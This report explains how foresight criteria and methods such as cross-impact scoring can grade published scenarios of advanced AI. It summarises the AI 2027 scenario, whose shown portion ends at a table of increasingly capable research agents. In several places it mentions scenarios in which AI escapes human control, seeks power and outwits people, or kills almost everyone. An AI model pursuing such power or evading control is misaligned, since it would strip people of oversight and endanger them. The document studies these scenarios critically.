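# Judging Published Scenarios of the Transition to Advanced AI by Foresight Criteria

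## What foresight researchers ask of a good scenario

Foresight is the practice and study of exploring several possible futures to inform decisions now. In this field, a scenario is an account of how and why the present could develop into a particular future. Companies and governments have used scenarios for more than half a century, and in the mid-2020s scenarios about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) began to reach policymakers and a wide public. In some of them, AI systems escape human control within a few years. In others, people gradually lose influence without a takeover, or the technology spreads through the economy over decades, much as electricity did. These accounts contradict one another, and it is too early to judge between them by what actually happened.

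Kuusi, Cuhls and Steinmüller (2015), in *Quality Criteria for Scientific Futures Research*, start from the textbook definition of knowledge as justified true belief. No one can establish the truth of any scenario's claims about a future year before that year comes, so readers can inspect only the justification. Weather forecasters have a long record that readers can check, but forecasters of advanced AI have none, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) explain in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation. The arrival of human-level AI is a one-time event, and in early 2026 they had no resolved forecast of it to score. They also cite an analysis of 95 older predictions about AI in which the experts' dates were indistinguishable from the non-experts'.

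Foresight researchers ask whether a scenario's events could happen and are consistent with each other, whether an outsider can follow the reasoning, and whether the scenario changes what readers expect.

### From Kahn to Shell

Herman Kahn, a strategist who wrote hypothetical stories about war at RAND, took the word "scenario" from the film business after Hollywood had replaced it with "screenplay". *Defining scenario* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2019) repeats an account that Kahn liked the word because it emphasized making a story more than forecasting. In 1967 Kahn and Anthony Wiener defined scenarios as hypothetical sequences of events that focus attention on causal processes and decision points. Under this definition, which Kuusi and colleagues still recommend, a scenario should show how a situation might come about, step by step, and what each actor could do at each step to prevent it, divert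 it or help it along. If a writer explains the steps fully but skips the actors' options, the reader sees a future without seeing where events could have gone otherwise.

Scenario planning won its reputation at the oil company Shell. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) recounts that in the early 1970s Shell's planners wrote scenarios ranging from producer states restricting the oil supply to continued growth without a crisis. When the 1973 embargo came, Shell's leaders had already worked through a disruption of that kind. The planners had concentrated on producers' revenues and the oil supply, not on the war that broke out that October, so they succeeded more by preparing Shell's leaders than by predicting events.

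Spaniol and Rowland compared more than 400 full and partial definitions of "scenario" and concluded that researchers in the field agree more than they acknowledge. By their account, a scenario is about the future, deals with outside forces, is possible and plausible, takes the form of a story, and belongs to a set of meaningfully different alternatives. The last criterion is a problem for several of the best-known AI scenarios, which tell a single story or one story with two endings.

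### What the scenario is for

Börjeson and colleagues (2006), in *Scenario types and techniques*, sort scenarios by the question the user wants answered. A predictive scenario describes what will happen, an exploratory scenario what could happen, and a normative scenario how to reach a chosen goal. They acknowledge that Kahn and Wiener would not have called predictions scenarios, but include predictions because many practitioners do.

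A scenario should be judged by standards that fit its type. Aalto University's teaching page *Scenarios* notes that forecasts emphasize accuracy, so a predictive scenario should give dates and probabilities that someone can later score. An exploratory scenario should be judged on its plausibility, consistency, challenge and the breadth of the set it belongs to, not on whether its events occurred. *Methods of future and scenario analysis* (Kosow and Gaßner, 2008) reports that normative scenarios seldom include probability estimates, because their writers assume that action can change the odds. Readers can still ask those writers to state the goal openly and to show who would have to do what, and with what resources. A plan for an international slowdown of AI development fails this test if no government in it has a reason to sign.

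One study can combine several of these types, and Kosow and Gaßner point out that every scenario is normative to some degree, since somebody chose which factors to include. If an AI scenario gives month-by-month dates but its authors also describe it as an illustration, it is partly predictive and partly exploratory, and a fair judge has to assess the two parts separately.

### The published criteria

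Foresight researchers often judge scenarios by five criteria: plausibility, internal consistency, usefulness, challenge and differentiation. Writers usually credit the list to Ian Wilson, who brought scenario planning to General Electric and published the criteria in 1998, and many know it from a 2013 review by Amer, Daim and Jetter. Abdelwahed and colleagues use the same five, and *Software-Engineering-as-an-Artifact* (Frattini, Feldt and Lenberg, 2026) applies them to a scenario of software that builds and maintains itself.

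Other lists partly overlap with this one. In *Measuring the Quality of Scenarios Generated using the Simple Scenarios Technique*, Önkal and Dhami judge migration scenarios by completeness, plausibility, relevance, coherence and transparency, but not by challenge. Kosow (2015) observed in *New outlooks in traceability and consistency of integrated scenarios* that such lists had circulated for decades without consensus and often with weak definitions. In *The Scenario Quality Assessment Method*, Curnin, Brooks and Brooks (2025) still found little research on how to ensure a scenario's quality. Anyone who picks a set of criteria therefore has to justify the choice.

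A plausible scenario is one that could happen, given stated reasons and evidence, even if it is unlikely. In *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, Wiek, Keeler and colleagues (2013) count a scenario as sufficiently plausible when it holds enough evidence for people to consider it "occurrable". Kuusi and colleagues test plausibility by asking whether a causal chain connects the pictured future to evidence available today, even if that evidence is only a weak early sign. They call a future without such a chain an "abstract possibility". A scenario in which AI systems take over more and more of a laboratory's programming passes this test because existing systems already do part of the work. A scenario in which a chatbot seizes every power grid overnight fails if it doesn't explain how the chatbot gets access.

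Many practitioners don't think an author should say how likely a scenario is. Ramirez, Lang and colleagues argue in *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight* that a good scenario is plausible but need not be probable, since nobody can judge the probabilities under deep uncertainty. Abdelwahed and colleagues treat all the scenarios in a set as equally plausible. The French foresight organisation Futuribles disagrees. Its *Can a Foresight Exercise be Evaluated?* says a conjecture has value if its author can explain convincingly how it would come about within a definite period, indicates how probable or uncertain it is, and words it precisely enough for people to tell at the end of the period whether it was right.

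Both positions have merit. A figure such as 12 per cent for an event without precedent may only look precise. But an author who commits to nothing can never be wrong, and Frattini and colleagues themselves call "may possibly happen" a deliberately low bar. AI scenarios can meet the demand from Futuribles much more easily for intermediate steps, such as a certain capability by a certain year, than for the final outcome, so it seems reasonable to insist on it for those steps.

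A scenario is internally consistent when its events, assumptions and actors' motives don't contradict one another. Abdelwahed and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version of the oil crisis. An embargo holds only while the producers' cartel acts together, so a scenario in which the cartel splits and the embargo continues is inconsistent. An AI scenario would have the same flaw if a chip shortage stopped all large training runs in spring and a record-sized run followed in summer, unless something ended the shortage in between, such as a new factory opening in May.

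Kosow regards consistency as a safeguard against arbitrariness and a substitute for empirical testing, which no scenario can undergo. It is necessary for plausibility but not sufficient, since a fantasy can be free of contradictions. She distinguishes four levels of consistency: within one scenario, across the scenarios of a set, between different forms of the same scenario (such as a narrative and a numerical model), and between the pictures of the world that underlie those forms. The third level matters for AI because some authors publish a forecasting model alongside their narrative, and the two can become inconsistent. Formal algorithms can find contradictions, but writers of storylines mostly rely on intuition.

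Some researchers who study how societies change object to the whole criterion of consistency. They argue that change comes from inconsistencies, so a perfectly consistent scenario may leave out what drives events. Kosow reports this argument and allows that authors can have good reasons to keep an inconsistency. It is probably sensible to accept a tension that the author points out and uses, but not a contradiction that the author has missed.

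A scenario is useful, or relevant, if it contains specific insights that bear on a decision. For example, an employment ministry can use a scenario that shows which jobs lose vacancies first, but can do little with one in which AI "transforms society".

Differentiation is how much the scenarios in a set differ in structure, rather than being variations on one story. A set passes if AI progress stalls in one scenario and continues in another where firms are slow to adopt AI. It fails if the same AI takeover happens in 2028, 2031 and 2035. Kosow and Gaßner reprint a good older example, the United Nations Environment Programme's four futures for 2002 to 2032, which each put a different priority first, whether markets, government policy, the security of the wealthy or sustainability. They add that people can keep apart about four or five scenarios at most.

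Kosow adds traceability to these five criteria, meaning how well an outsider can follow how the authors made a scenario and what it assumes. Outsiders need to know this reasoning to decide whether to rely on the scenario. Kosow says they should be able to trace four things: which future developments the authors assumed, how they thought those developments influence one another, how they put each scenario together, and why they chose these scenarios and no others. An AI scenario meets this criterion if its authors publish the calculation behind each date and list the endings they dropped, but not if they have human-level AI arrive in 2029 without explaining why.

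Traceability is hard to achieve even for people who try. Kosow studied two projects that used a method designed to make assumptions explicit, one on environmental modelling for Germany in 2030 and one on the water supply of Lima in 2040, and interviewed 32 people inside and outside them. The interviewees found the assumed developments easy to trace, but outsiders and people without training in the method had much more trouble with the links between developments and with the choice of scenarios. A long appendix of assumptions is therefore weak evidence of traceability, and an explanation of how the developments are linked is better evidence.

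### Challenge and the ghost scenario

A scenario has challenge if it gives its intended readers reason to revise their default expectation, the future they already assume, often without stating it. Kees van der Heijden, a former Shell planner, described challenge as a new viewpoint on the issue. Ramirez and colleagues call the default expectation the "ghost scenario" and build the whole exercise around it, first finding out what the users take for granted and then writing scenarios that plausibly contradict it.

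Planners at Fazer, a Finnish food producer, interviewed senior managers and listed 15 assumptions shared across the business. Earlier discussions had asked what would happen if sales volumes or margins fell sharply, but the planners found those questions too focused on the company to stretch anyone's thinking. The new scenarios looked at changes outside the company. Managers had treated climate change mainly as a matter of cutting the company's emissions, but one scenario made them consider a future in which countermeasures fail and the crops Fazer depends on suffer badly.

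At Unum, a British insurer that sells employee benefits, the ghost scenario concerned AI directly. In a survey before the 2025 exercise, most executives extrapolated current trends and expected moderate disruption to employment. Workshop participants then received cards with opposing claims, for instance that AI creates high-skilled jobs and that it displaces jobs widely, and had to work out a chain of events that could lead to each outcome by 2040. The final set included the ghost scenario and three alternatives.

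How much a scenario challenges expectations therefore depends on who reads it. When Frattini and colleagues presented their scenario to four managers, two replied that parts of their industry already worked that way, while the other two rated it clearly novel. Unum could ask its executives what they expected, but a judge of a published AI scenario has to identify the intended reader from the work itself and then use surveys, official plans or investments to infer what that reader expects by default.

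Default expectations also change, so a scenario should be compared with what readers expected when it was published. According to Sarma and colleagues, the median date for human-level AI on the forecasting platform Metaculus fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. A scenario that put human-level AI in the early 2030s would have surprised most of those forecasters in 2020 but matched their median by early 2026.

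### The vocabulary of AI scenarios, and three disputes

An AI model is a program that acquires its abilities through training, which automatically adjusts the program's many internal numbers using large amounts of data. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, learn mostly from text. Compute is the processing power used to train and run a model. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has several definitions; Sarma and colleagues use it to mean systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive work. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of AI researchers, which may speed up AI progress.

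Much disagreement comes from these words. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues recommend distinguishing three stages: a capability first exists, companies use it, and society measurably changes. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

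Other disagreements survive any amount of definition. Sarma and colleagues trace the spread of AGI timelines to three open questions.

One question is whether today's kind of model will reach AGI if developers add compute and data, or whether AGI needs a new approach. Those who think scaling will be enough point out that performance has improved predictably as compute grew over several orders of magnitude, and that one kind of system now handles coding, mathematics and medicine. Doubters reply that the models lack an internal picture of how the world works and cannot reason reliably about causes, and that the supply of good human-written text may run out between 2026 and 2032. A stronger objection is that current models could not even invent their own successors. Sarma and colleagues would look for the answer in the results of training runs that cost ten billion dollars or more, and in whether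 the gains carry over to unfamiliar tasks.

Another dispute is about diffusion, or how fast a capability spreads through the economy once it exists. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, and very capable systems might remove the obstacles to their own adoption. But regulation, liability, public resistance and the time needed to build factories and robots could slow adoption. American manufacturing took two to four decades to turn electrification into higher productivity. The evidence up to early 2026 was mixed. In a trial with the AI tools of early 2025, experienced programmers worked 19 per cent slower with the tools but believed they were 20 per cent faster, though such a result is weak evidence about far more capable systems.

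The "takeoff" dispute is about how fast capabilities will grow after AI reaches human level. Some think automated AI research might accelerate itself until years of progress take only months or weeks, perhaps inside a laboratory before outsiders notice. Others expect the same acceleration to happen publicly over years. A third group thinks shortages of hardware, data or ideas will hold progress back for a decade or more, however much AI contributes. The best evidence would be the share of AI research that AI systems perform, but AI companies own most of the data on that.

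The answers combine, so fast gains with slow diffusion, for example, would leave the public with few warning signs until late. Every AI scenario assumes an answer to all three questions, stated or not, so the questions make a convenient checklist of driving uncertainties, the open questions whose answers decide which future follows. The checklist omits alignment because Sarma and colleagues set out to explain disagreement about timing, but in many scenarios the outcome depends on whether alignment succeeds. Their review synthesizes other people's work, and they disclose that language models drafted most of its text.

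### Grading a published scenario

Five criteria suit any published AI scenario, and a sixth, differentiation, applies when the work is a set of scenarios. This report omits usefulness because it depends on one organisation's decision, and most of these works address a broad public. It includes driving uncertainties as a separate criterion, which covers both Kahn and Wiener's question about what each actor could have done otherwise and Futuribles' request for stated uncertainty.

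| Criterion | Met | Partly met | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Reasons and evidence support each main step from the present to the outcome | One decisive step lacks support | The outcome arrives without a path to it |
| Internal consistency | Events, assumptions and motives fit together | Contradictions touch details, and the main story survives them | The outcome depends on a contradiction |
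| Visible driving uncertainties | The authors name the open questions that decide the outcome and show what other answers would change | The authors name some of them, or name them and follow only one answer | The story runs as if nothing else could happen |
| Challenge | The intended reader gets good reason to revise a central expectation | The reasons affect only timing or detail, or only some of the intended readers | The intended reader already expected all of it |
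| Traceability | An outsider can follow the assumptions, the links between them and the choice of story | The assumptions are open, but the links or the choice are not | The reader gets conclusions only |
| Differentiation (sets only) | The scenarios differ in their causes | Some differ in their causes, others only in degree | One story recurs with other dates or a milder ending |

Each grade needs a stated reason, so that readers who disagree can see where they differ. Adding the grades up would be a mistake, because thorough documentation doesn't make up for a contradiction at the centre of a scenario.

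A scenario can get a low grade for challenge because it is a restatement, meaning that its conclusion already lies in its premises and its intended reader has nothing to revise. The test is whether the ending still follows from the premises when the events are removed. If an author assumes that AI systems will seek power, that they will outwit every human, and that nobody will notice in time, humanity loses whatever else happens. An optimistic restatement assumes that institutions always adapt in time and ends with institutions that have adapted. Another sign of restatement is one-sided evidence. Kuusi and colleagues do not count a study as research if it collects the facts in favour of one future and ignores similar facts that point elsewhere.

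The test needs care because the conclusion of any valid argument is contained in its premises. Whether a scenario is a restatement therefore depends on the second half of the definition, which varies with the reader. Someone who has never considered that an AI system might seek power can learn a good deal from the pessimistic story above, provided the author argues for the premise, while a reader who already accepts the premise finds only the same belief with characters and dates added.

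## How outsiders can test a scenario that is already published

Outsiders grading a published scenario have the text and sometimes an appendix or a forecasting model, but they seldom have access to the discussions behind it. They usually start by picking out the factors that decide the ending, noting which state of each factor the author assumed, and listing the states the author could have assumed instead.

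### Listing the combinations

Morphological analysis starts from a list of factors and the states each can take. The analyst forms every combination of states and then removes those whose states cannot occur together. Suppose an AI scenario depends on three factors with two states each: progress is fast or slow, the leading powers race each other or make a deal to limit development, and government oversight of AI companies is weak or strong. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations.

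To find the combinations to remove, the analyst takes two factors at a time and asks whether each pair of states could hold at once. A reader might decide that a deal cannot coexist with weak oversight, because nobody could check whether the parties complied. This exclusion removes two of the eight combinations. Working in pairs saves much work in larger studies. Ten factors with three states each have 59,049 combinations, but the analyst has to judge only 405 pairs of states, and a computer can then remove every combination that contains an excluded pair.

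Pairwise exclusion can miss contradictions, because three states may be compatible two at a time and still be impossible together. A company might have enough money for any two of a record training run, a large safety programme and a steep price cut, but not for all three. Analysts may also be tempted to strike out whatever seems odd, which would leave only the futures that everybody already expected, so each exclusion needs a written reason.

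The list of combinations is most useful for finding what a published set of scenarios leaves out. If every scenario in the set assumes a race, the set covers at most four of the eight combinations above, however different the plots are.

A more basic limit is that pairwise exclusion checks only whether developments can coexist. Kosow distinguishes such checks from those that consider which development influences which. Fast progress, a deal and strong oversight can all exist in the same month, but the method doesn't show whether they would last.

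### Scoring how the factors influence each other

Cross-impact balance analysis, which Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle published in 2006, adds the direction and strength of each influence. The analyst judges how far each state of one factor favours or hinders each state of every other factor, on a scale from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly favours). Zero means no direct influence. To test a combination, the analyst adds up all the scores that its states give to a particular state s:

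B(s) = C(z₁→s) + C(z₂→s) + … + C(zₙ→s)

Here z₁ to zₙ are the states that the scenario assumes for its n factors, C is the score for one influence, and B(s) is the total support for state s. A factor has no influence on itself, so that term is zero. The combination is consistent if, for every factor i,

B(zᵢ) ≥ B(s) for every alternative state s of factor i.

In words, no factor may have an alternative state with a higher sum than the state the scenario assumes. A tie is allowed.

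The following example is invented, so its scores are not findings about AI. It uses the same three factors as before. The table lists scores for the first state of each target factor, and the second state has the same score with the opposite sign. For instance, a race scores +2 for fast progress, so it scores −2 for slow progress.

| Influence of | on fast progress | on a race | on weak oversight |
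|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | – | +2 | +1 |
| Slow progress | – | −1 | −1 |
| Race | +2 | – | +2 |
| Deal | −2 | – | −2 |
| Weak oversight | +1 | 0 | – |
| Strong oversight | −1 | 0 | – |

The combination of fast progress, a race and weak oversight is internally consistent because each assumed state scores higher than its alternative. Fast progress receives +2 from the race and +1 from weak oversight, for a total of +3, while slow progress scores −3. The race receives +2 from fast progress, while a deal scores −2. Weak oversight receives +1 from fast progress and +2 from the race, for a total of +3, while strong oversight scores −3.

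The combination of slow progress, a deal and strong oversight is also internally consistent. Slow progress scores +3 from the deal and strong oversight together, the deal scores +1 from slow progress, and strong oversight scores +1 from slow progress and +2 from the deal.

Pairwise exclusion did not rule out the combination of fast progress, a deal and strong oversight, but the combination fails on pace and rivalry. Fast progress scores −3, with −2 from the deal and −1 from strong oversight, while slow progress scores +3. The deal scores −2 because of fast progress, while a race scores +2. Only oversight is stable, with strong oversight at +1 and weak oversight at −1.

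The next table gives the sums for all eight combinations. The sums for each factor's two states are equal in size and opposite in sign here, so an assumed state holds whenever its own sum is zero or more.

| Combination | Sum for assumed pace | Sum for assumed rivalry | Sum for assumed oversight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, race, weak | +3 | +2 | +3 | Holds |
| Fast, race, strong | +1 | +2 | −3 | Fails on oversight |
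| Fast, deal, weak | −1 | −2 | −1 | Fails on all three |
| Fast, deal, strong | −3 | −2 | +1 | Fails on pace and rivalry |
| Slow, race, weak | −3 | −1 | +1 | Fails on pace and rivalry |
| Slow, race, strong | −1 | −1 | −1 | Fails on all three |
| Slow, deal, weak | +1 | +1 | −3 | Fails on oversight |
| Slow, deal, strong | +3 | +1 | +3 | Holds |

An outsider can test how much depends on a single judgement by changing one score. The score of +2 from fast progress to a race is based on the view that governments respond to rapid advances by trying harder to win. Someone who thinks that rapid advances frighten governments into negotiating might change it to −1. A race then has −1 against +1 for a deal, so the combination of fast progress, race and weak oversight fails on rivalry. The only combination left is slow progress with a deal and strong oversight. A smaller change, from +2 to +1 or even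 to 0, would have altered nothing, so disagreement about this influence matters only if it is about the sign.

Conversely, if slow progress favoured a race by +1, perhaps because laggards saw a chance to catch up, only the race scenario would survive. Two analysts could thus use the same factors and arithmetic, disagree about two cells in the table, and report opposite futures. Readers therefore have good reason to distrust any result published without its scores. The method is also useful in an argument, because it narrows a disagreement about the whole future to a question about how governments react to the speed of progress.

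Even with the changed score, fast progress has a sum of −3. An author who wants it to continue under a deal with strong oversight has to raise that sum to at least zero. Adding a joint research project that keeps working at full speed under inspection might be enough, if the author can explain why the parties would fund it.

If the reader takes the scores from the author's own text, the test checks internal consistency, and a failure means that the author's claims conflict with each other. Scores from other experts test whether the scenario is plausible. A failure in that case means that the author and those experts disagree, and the sums show what they disagree about.

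The integers can look more objective than they are, since each one is somebody's opinion. The method also treats influences in pairs and adds them up. In the example, a deal slows progress by the same amount whether oversight is weak or strong, although a deal without inspectors might not slow it. The method also takes a lot of work, since ten factors with three states each require 810 scores. That is twice as many judgements as pairwise exclusion requires, because the analyst has to consider both directions of influence.

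### An audit of the climate panel's storylines

Climate researchers have tried the method on scenarios that were already in wide use. The *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*, published in 2000 by the United Nations' climate panel, the IPCC, contains four storylines about how societies and their greenhouse gas emissions might develop. One divides into three groups, in which the world relies mainly on fossil fuels, mainly on other energy sources, or on a balance of the two. In another, regions remain self-reliant, the population keeps growing, and technology changes more slowly than in the other storylines.

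Schweizer and Kriegler (2012), in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, reconstructed the assumptions in these four storylines about how one factor influences another, and scored each storyline for consistency. They also used the scores to construct and rank a very large number of other combinations of the factors. The four storylines varied widely in internal consistency, and the published set contained too few futures with highly carbon-intensive development. Kosow adds that the set omitted several fully consistent scenarios.

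Missing scenarios are probably a more valuable finding than contradictions, because a careful reader may notice a contradiction without any scoring but is unlikely to notice that a scenario is missing.

The panel's storylines also came with numerical models, and researchers who write about such combined scenarios often say that modelling will reveal inconsistencies in the story. Kosow takes the audit as a sign that this doesn't happen automatically, since a model can check only the parts of a story that it covers. Similarly, if an AI scenario comes with a forecasting model of computing power and research speed, that model cannot reveal a contradiction in how the story's governments behave.

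The auditors' own judgements may have produced the result. *2008-2010 Energy Fellowship Report* describes an earlier study of the same storylines in which Schweizer changed individual scores. The highly carbon-intensive futures remained consistent. Scenarios from the group with the lowest carbon dioxide emissions became much more consistent once she assumed that global environmental policy had a stronger influence. The finding about carbon-intensive futures therefore deserves more trust, because it depends less on who did the scoring, while the low-emission result identifies a policy assumption that such a future needs. Schweizer also noted that actual emissions had recently followed the highest rates the panel considered. This supports the audit, though a few years of data cannot settle a question about the whole century.

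Schweizer's larger concern was overconfidence. Past long-term forecasts of American energy demand had been too high by nearly 75 per cent on average. One remedy is to break a big judgement into many small ones, as cross-impact scoring does. Another is to have people write down why their judgement might be wrong. Schweizer applied this second technique to American electricity demand in 2050 and got a much wider range than the official projections gave. Anyone who scores an AI scenario can combine the two by noting, next to each score, the best reason for a different one.

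### Change that passes through unstable states

A combination that is consistent in this sense tends to stay as it is, which strengthens the objection that social change comes from inconsistencies. For example, a country that has just overthrown a dictator may hold free elections while the old secret police is still at work. An auditor who rejects every inconsistent combination would reject the periods of greatest change. According to Kosow, this debate has drawn attention to scenarios that are slightly inconsistent.

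But the sums also show where an unstable combination is heading. Schweizer read the less consistent emissions scenarios as descriptions of a transition. She did not rule them out as impossible, but she disputed that they described long-term trends as plausibly as the others did.

In the invented example, fast progress under a deal with strong oversight is unstable because pace and rivalry are both under pressure to change. If progress slows before the deal breaks, the result is slow progress, a deal and strong oversight, which is stable. If the deal breaks first, the powers race, oversight then weakens, and the world reaches the other stable combination. A scenario can pass through the unstable combination, and may be better for it, as long as the author explains which change comes first and why. But an author who leaves the world there for ten years should explain what keeps it in place.

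This reply defends cross-impact scoring, but only for the end of a scenario and for any condition that the author presents as lasting. Readers need some other way to check the events in between.

### Checking the order of events

Most work on automated scenario building has dealt with end states, but in October 2026 Abdelwahed and colleagues presented Polyscene, a program that applies the foresight criteria to a whole sequence of events. The analyst describes the starting situation, the kinds of event that can occur, the conditions each event requires, the changes it causes, and what every actor wants. The program then searches all sequences up to a fixed number of events and keeps one valid sequence for each different ending. It was designed to write new scenarios rather than grade existing ones, but a reader can apply its rules by hand to a published scenario.

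| Criterion | Rule in Polyscene |
|---|---|
| Plausibility | Each action serves its actor's aims, responds to an action against that actor, or sets up a later action that does so. Events connect to one another, and an accident must affect what some actor does later. |
| Internal consistency | Conditions that exclude each other never hold together at any point in the sequence. |
| Relevance | Something the organisation cares about ends up different from how it began. |
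| Challenge | The ending differs from a stated conventional outcome on at least one driving factor. |
| Differentiation | No two scenarios in the set end with the same values for the driving factors. |

A reader of an AI scenario can catch contradictions by keeping a running list of what is true after each event. Checking only whether each event can happen at its moment would miss some of them. In the simplified oil crisis, for example, a united cartel can declare an embargo and can later split, and the contradiction appears only after the split.

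The same example has 14 possible sequences of at most three events, including the empty one, and the rules remove 12 of them. Ten contain a war or a split in the cartel that affects nobody's later actions. Two more don't affect Shell's concern, the importing country's ability to buy oil. In one of the two remaining sequences, war breaks out, the United States resupplies Israel, and the cartel imposes an embargo. In the other, the cartel splits and the economy grows.

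Abdelwahed and colleagues then tried Polyscene on real events. For a study of war, they chose China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States, and based the starting situation, on 1 January 2021, mainly on a week of news reports sorted by computer into types of event. The conventional outcome was that none of the 15 pairs of countries would be at war. With a limit of five events, Polyscene produced eight scenarios, and five of the pairs went to war in at least one of them. By 1 January 2026, three of these five pairs had fought: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. Iran and Ukraine had not, nor had Russia and the United States. None of the ten pairs that stayed at peace in every scenario had fought.

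Someone who picked five pairs at random would catch all three wars about once in 45 attempts. Random picking is too easy a standard to beat, however, because anybody who followed the news in January 2021 would have considered Iran and Israel a likelier pair than China and Ukraine. Abdelwahed and colleagues also wrote the rules after the wars happened, and they present the look back as an illustration, not as a separate test.

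The individual steps are less convincing than the list of wars. In the Russia-Ukraine scenario, Ukraine asks Iran for support against Russia before the invasion, even though the program's own starting data list Iran as hostile to Ukraine and a trading partner of Russia. A sequence can evidently follow all the plausibility rules and still contain a step that few readers would believe.

The second study, on shipping, has the same weakness. It covered the Suez Canal, the Panama Canal, the port of Baltimore and the Strait of Hormuz, again from January 2021 and with five events. For each route the program found three outcomes, such as a closed route, diverted ships, or both. The Suez set included the diversion of container ships that began in December 2023, but the cause in the program's version was a blocked canal, not the attacks on ships in the Red Sea that actually caused it. The set also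 included the closure and diversion of March 2021, when the *Ever Given* ran aground, but Abdelwahed and colleagues did not count this as a success because they had used it to calibrate the program.

Polyscene missed the production stops of January 2024, when Tesla, Volvo Cars, Suzuki and Michelin halted European plants because parts and materials were late. Its limit on the length of event chains was too low to reach a stop. For Panama, the program produced a scenario in which a blockage diverted ships around South America. The actual cause was drought, and the shipping company Maersk moved cargo across the country by rail, an option the model did not include. Three of the 11 outcomes that counted across the four routes occurred.

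An author may predict the right outcome for the wrong reason, so a correct ending doesn't by itself show that the causal story was good. Anyone who later compares an AI scenario with events would judge it more fairly by scoring the steps and the ending separately.

Polyscene's rule for challenge usefully requires someone to state the conventional outcome before judging whether a scenario departs from it. But the rule is easy to satisfy, because a difference in one factor is enough and the program does not check whether the reader is given any reason to believe it. In both case studies, a script set the conventional outcome to the starting conditions, as if everyone expected nothing to change. That would be a poor assumption for AI, since many readers already expect rapid progress.

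### Grading 213 pandemic scenarios

All these methods require close work on a few scenarios. For a large collection, an auditor can use a coding scheme to record which features each scenario has. Crawford and Wright (2022), in *The value of mass-produced COVID-19 scenarios*, did this for scenarios from the first half of 2020, when consultancies, research groups and public bodies produced many of them. Cairns and Wright had suspected in an earlier essay that such scenarios were too general and too remote from the people they described.

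Crawford and Wright first found 262 possible scenarios in 64 publications. They removed repeats, texts that were not about the future, and forecasts without any narrative, which left 43 publications. Two raters who knew about scenario planning but not the study's propositions then coded every scenario on 11 characteristics. They worked separately, then met until they agreed on everything. In the process they decided that some apparent scenarios were parts of others, and the final count was 213.

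Some of the characteristics concerned how the scenarios were made. Authors with no connection to the organisations or communities in question wrote 77 per cent of the scenarios. Decision-makers from the affected organisations took part in only five publications, which contained 25 scenarios. The pandemic changed almost daily, but only five organisations returned to their scenarios during the period, and only one redrafted them to reflect new information. More encouragingly, about 55 per cent of the scenarios involved at least some group work, despite the restrictions on meeting.

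Most of the scenarios were thin. About 85 per cent described a single point in time without the events leading to it, and 83 per cent were simple, often just a paragraph or a few bullet points. Both were true of 76 per cent. About two thirds addressed a general audience. Publications most often contained three scenarios, usually a best case, a worst case and something in between. Crawford and Wright were more positive about the 63 per cent that explored possible futures whether or not anyone wanted them.

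A single Economist Intelligence Unit publication contributed 48 of the 213 scenarios, so that publisher's habits weigh heavily in all of these percentages. Crawford and Wright also report that only 16 publications, or 7.5 per cent of the dataset, drew any implications for action. But that figure comes from dividing publications by scenarios. The dataset has 43 publications, so the share that drew implications is 37 per cent.

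One of Crawford and Wright's comparisons is weaker evidence for the benefits of participation than it seems. The Economist Intelligence Unit's scenarios frequently used words such as "countries", "global" and "economy", while scenarios made with decision-makers referred to students, patients and ports. Crawford and Wright see this as a benefit of participation, but the second group wrote for a university, schools, hospitals, a city and the shipping industry, and would presumably have mentioned such people and places anyway.

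A coding scheme of this kind is good at detecting what a scenario lacks. A scenario without a chain of events cannot meet the standard for plausibility, whoever reads it, and two raters can quickly establish that the chain is missing. The scheme is much less useful for scenarios that pass. The raters recorded whether a causal chain was present and how elaborate it was, but not whether a virologist or an economist would have accepted it. Crawford and Wright also could not find out how the scenarios affected their readers. Long, detailed AI scenarios would score well on complexity almost by default, so counting features would settle little, and the auditor has to examine the causal links themselves.

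Outsiders can easily copy one practice from the pandemic study. The Red Team Analysis Society, a consultancy, kept its three original scenarios unchanged and compared them with events as infections and deaths rose, moving from one scenario to another as the numbers changed. A reader of an AI scenario can do the same by listing its dated intermediate steps when it is published and checking each one after its date has passed.

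## AI 2027 and its two endings

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story in which an American company automates its own research and builds superintelligence before the end of 2027. In one ending, AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, a small committee of Americans keeps control of it. The story's stated goal is predictive accuracy, and it recommends neither ending.

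Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher. In 2021 he wrote a similar scenario that anticipated American controls on chip exports and training runs costing 100 million dollars. For AI 2027, the team started from the present, wrote the first few months, asked what would happen next, and repeated this until they reached an ending. They discarded the draft and started again many times. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out a crisis in assigned roles, and on comments from more than 100 people. They finished the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them. They then looked for the most likely way that people could stay in control from the same starting point, and found this slowdown ending harder to write.

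### From coding agents to superintelligence

In the story, the public sees clumsy AI assistants in 2025, while coding agents already save some programmers hours or days. OpenBrain, a fictional company, concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research, so each model helps to build the next. *AI 2027* estimates this effect at each stage by comparing the speed of algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods, with what the company would achieve without AI. It attributes about half of all AI progress to algorithms and the rest to more compute.

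| Date in the story | Model | Ability | Algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Solves well-defined coding problems but needs careful management | 1.5 times as fast |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Almost matches top human experts at designing and running experiments | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Codes better, faster and more cheaply than the best human | 4 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Does AI research better than any human | About 50 times |

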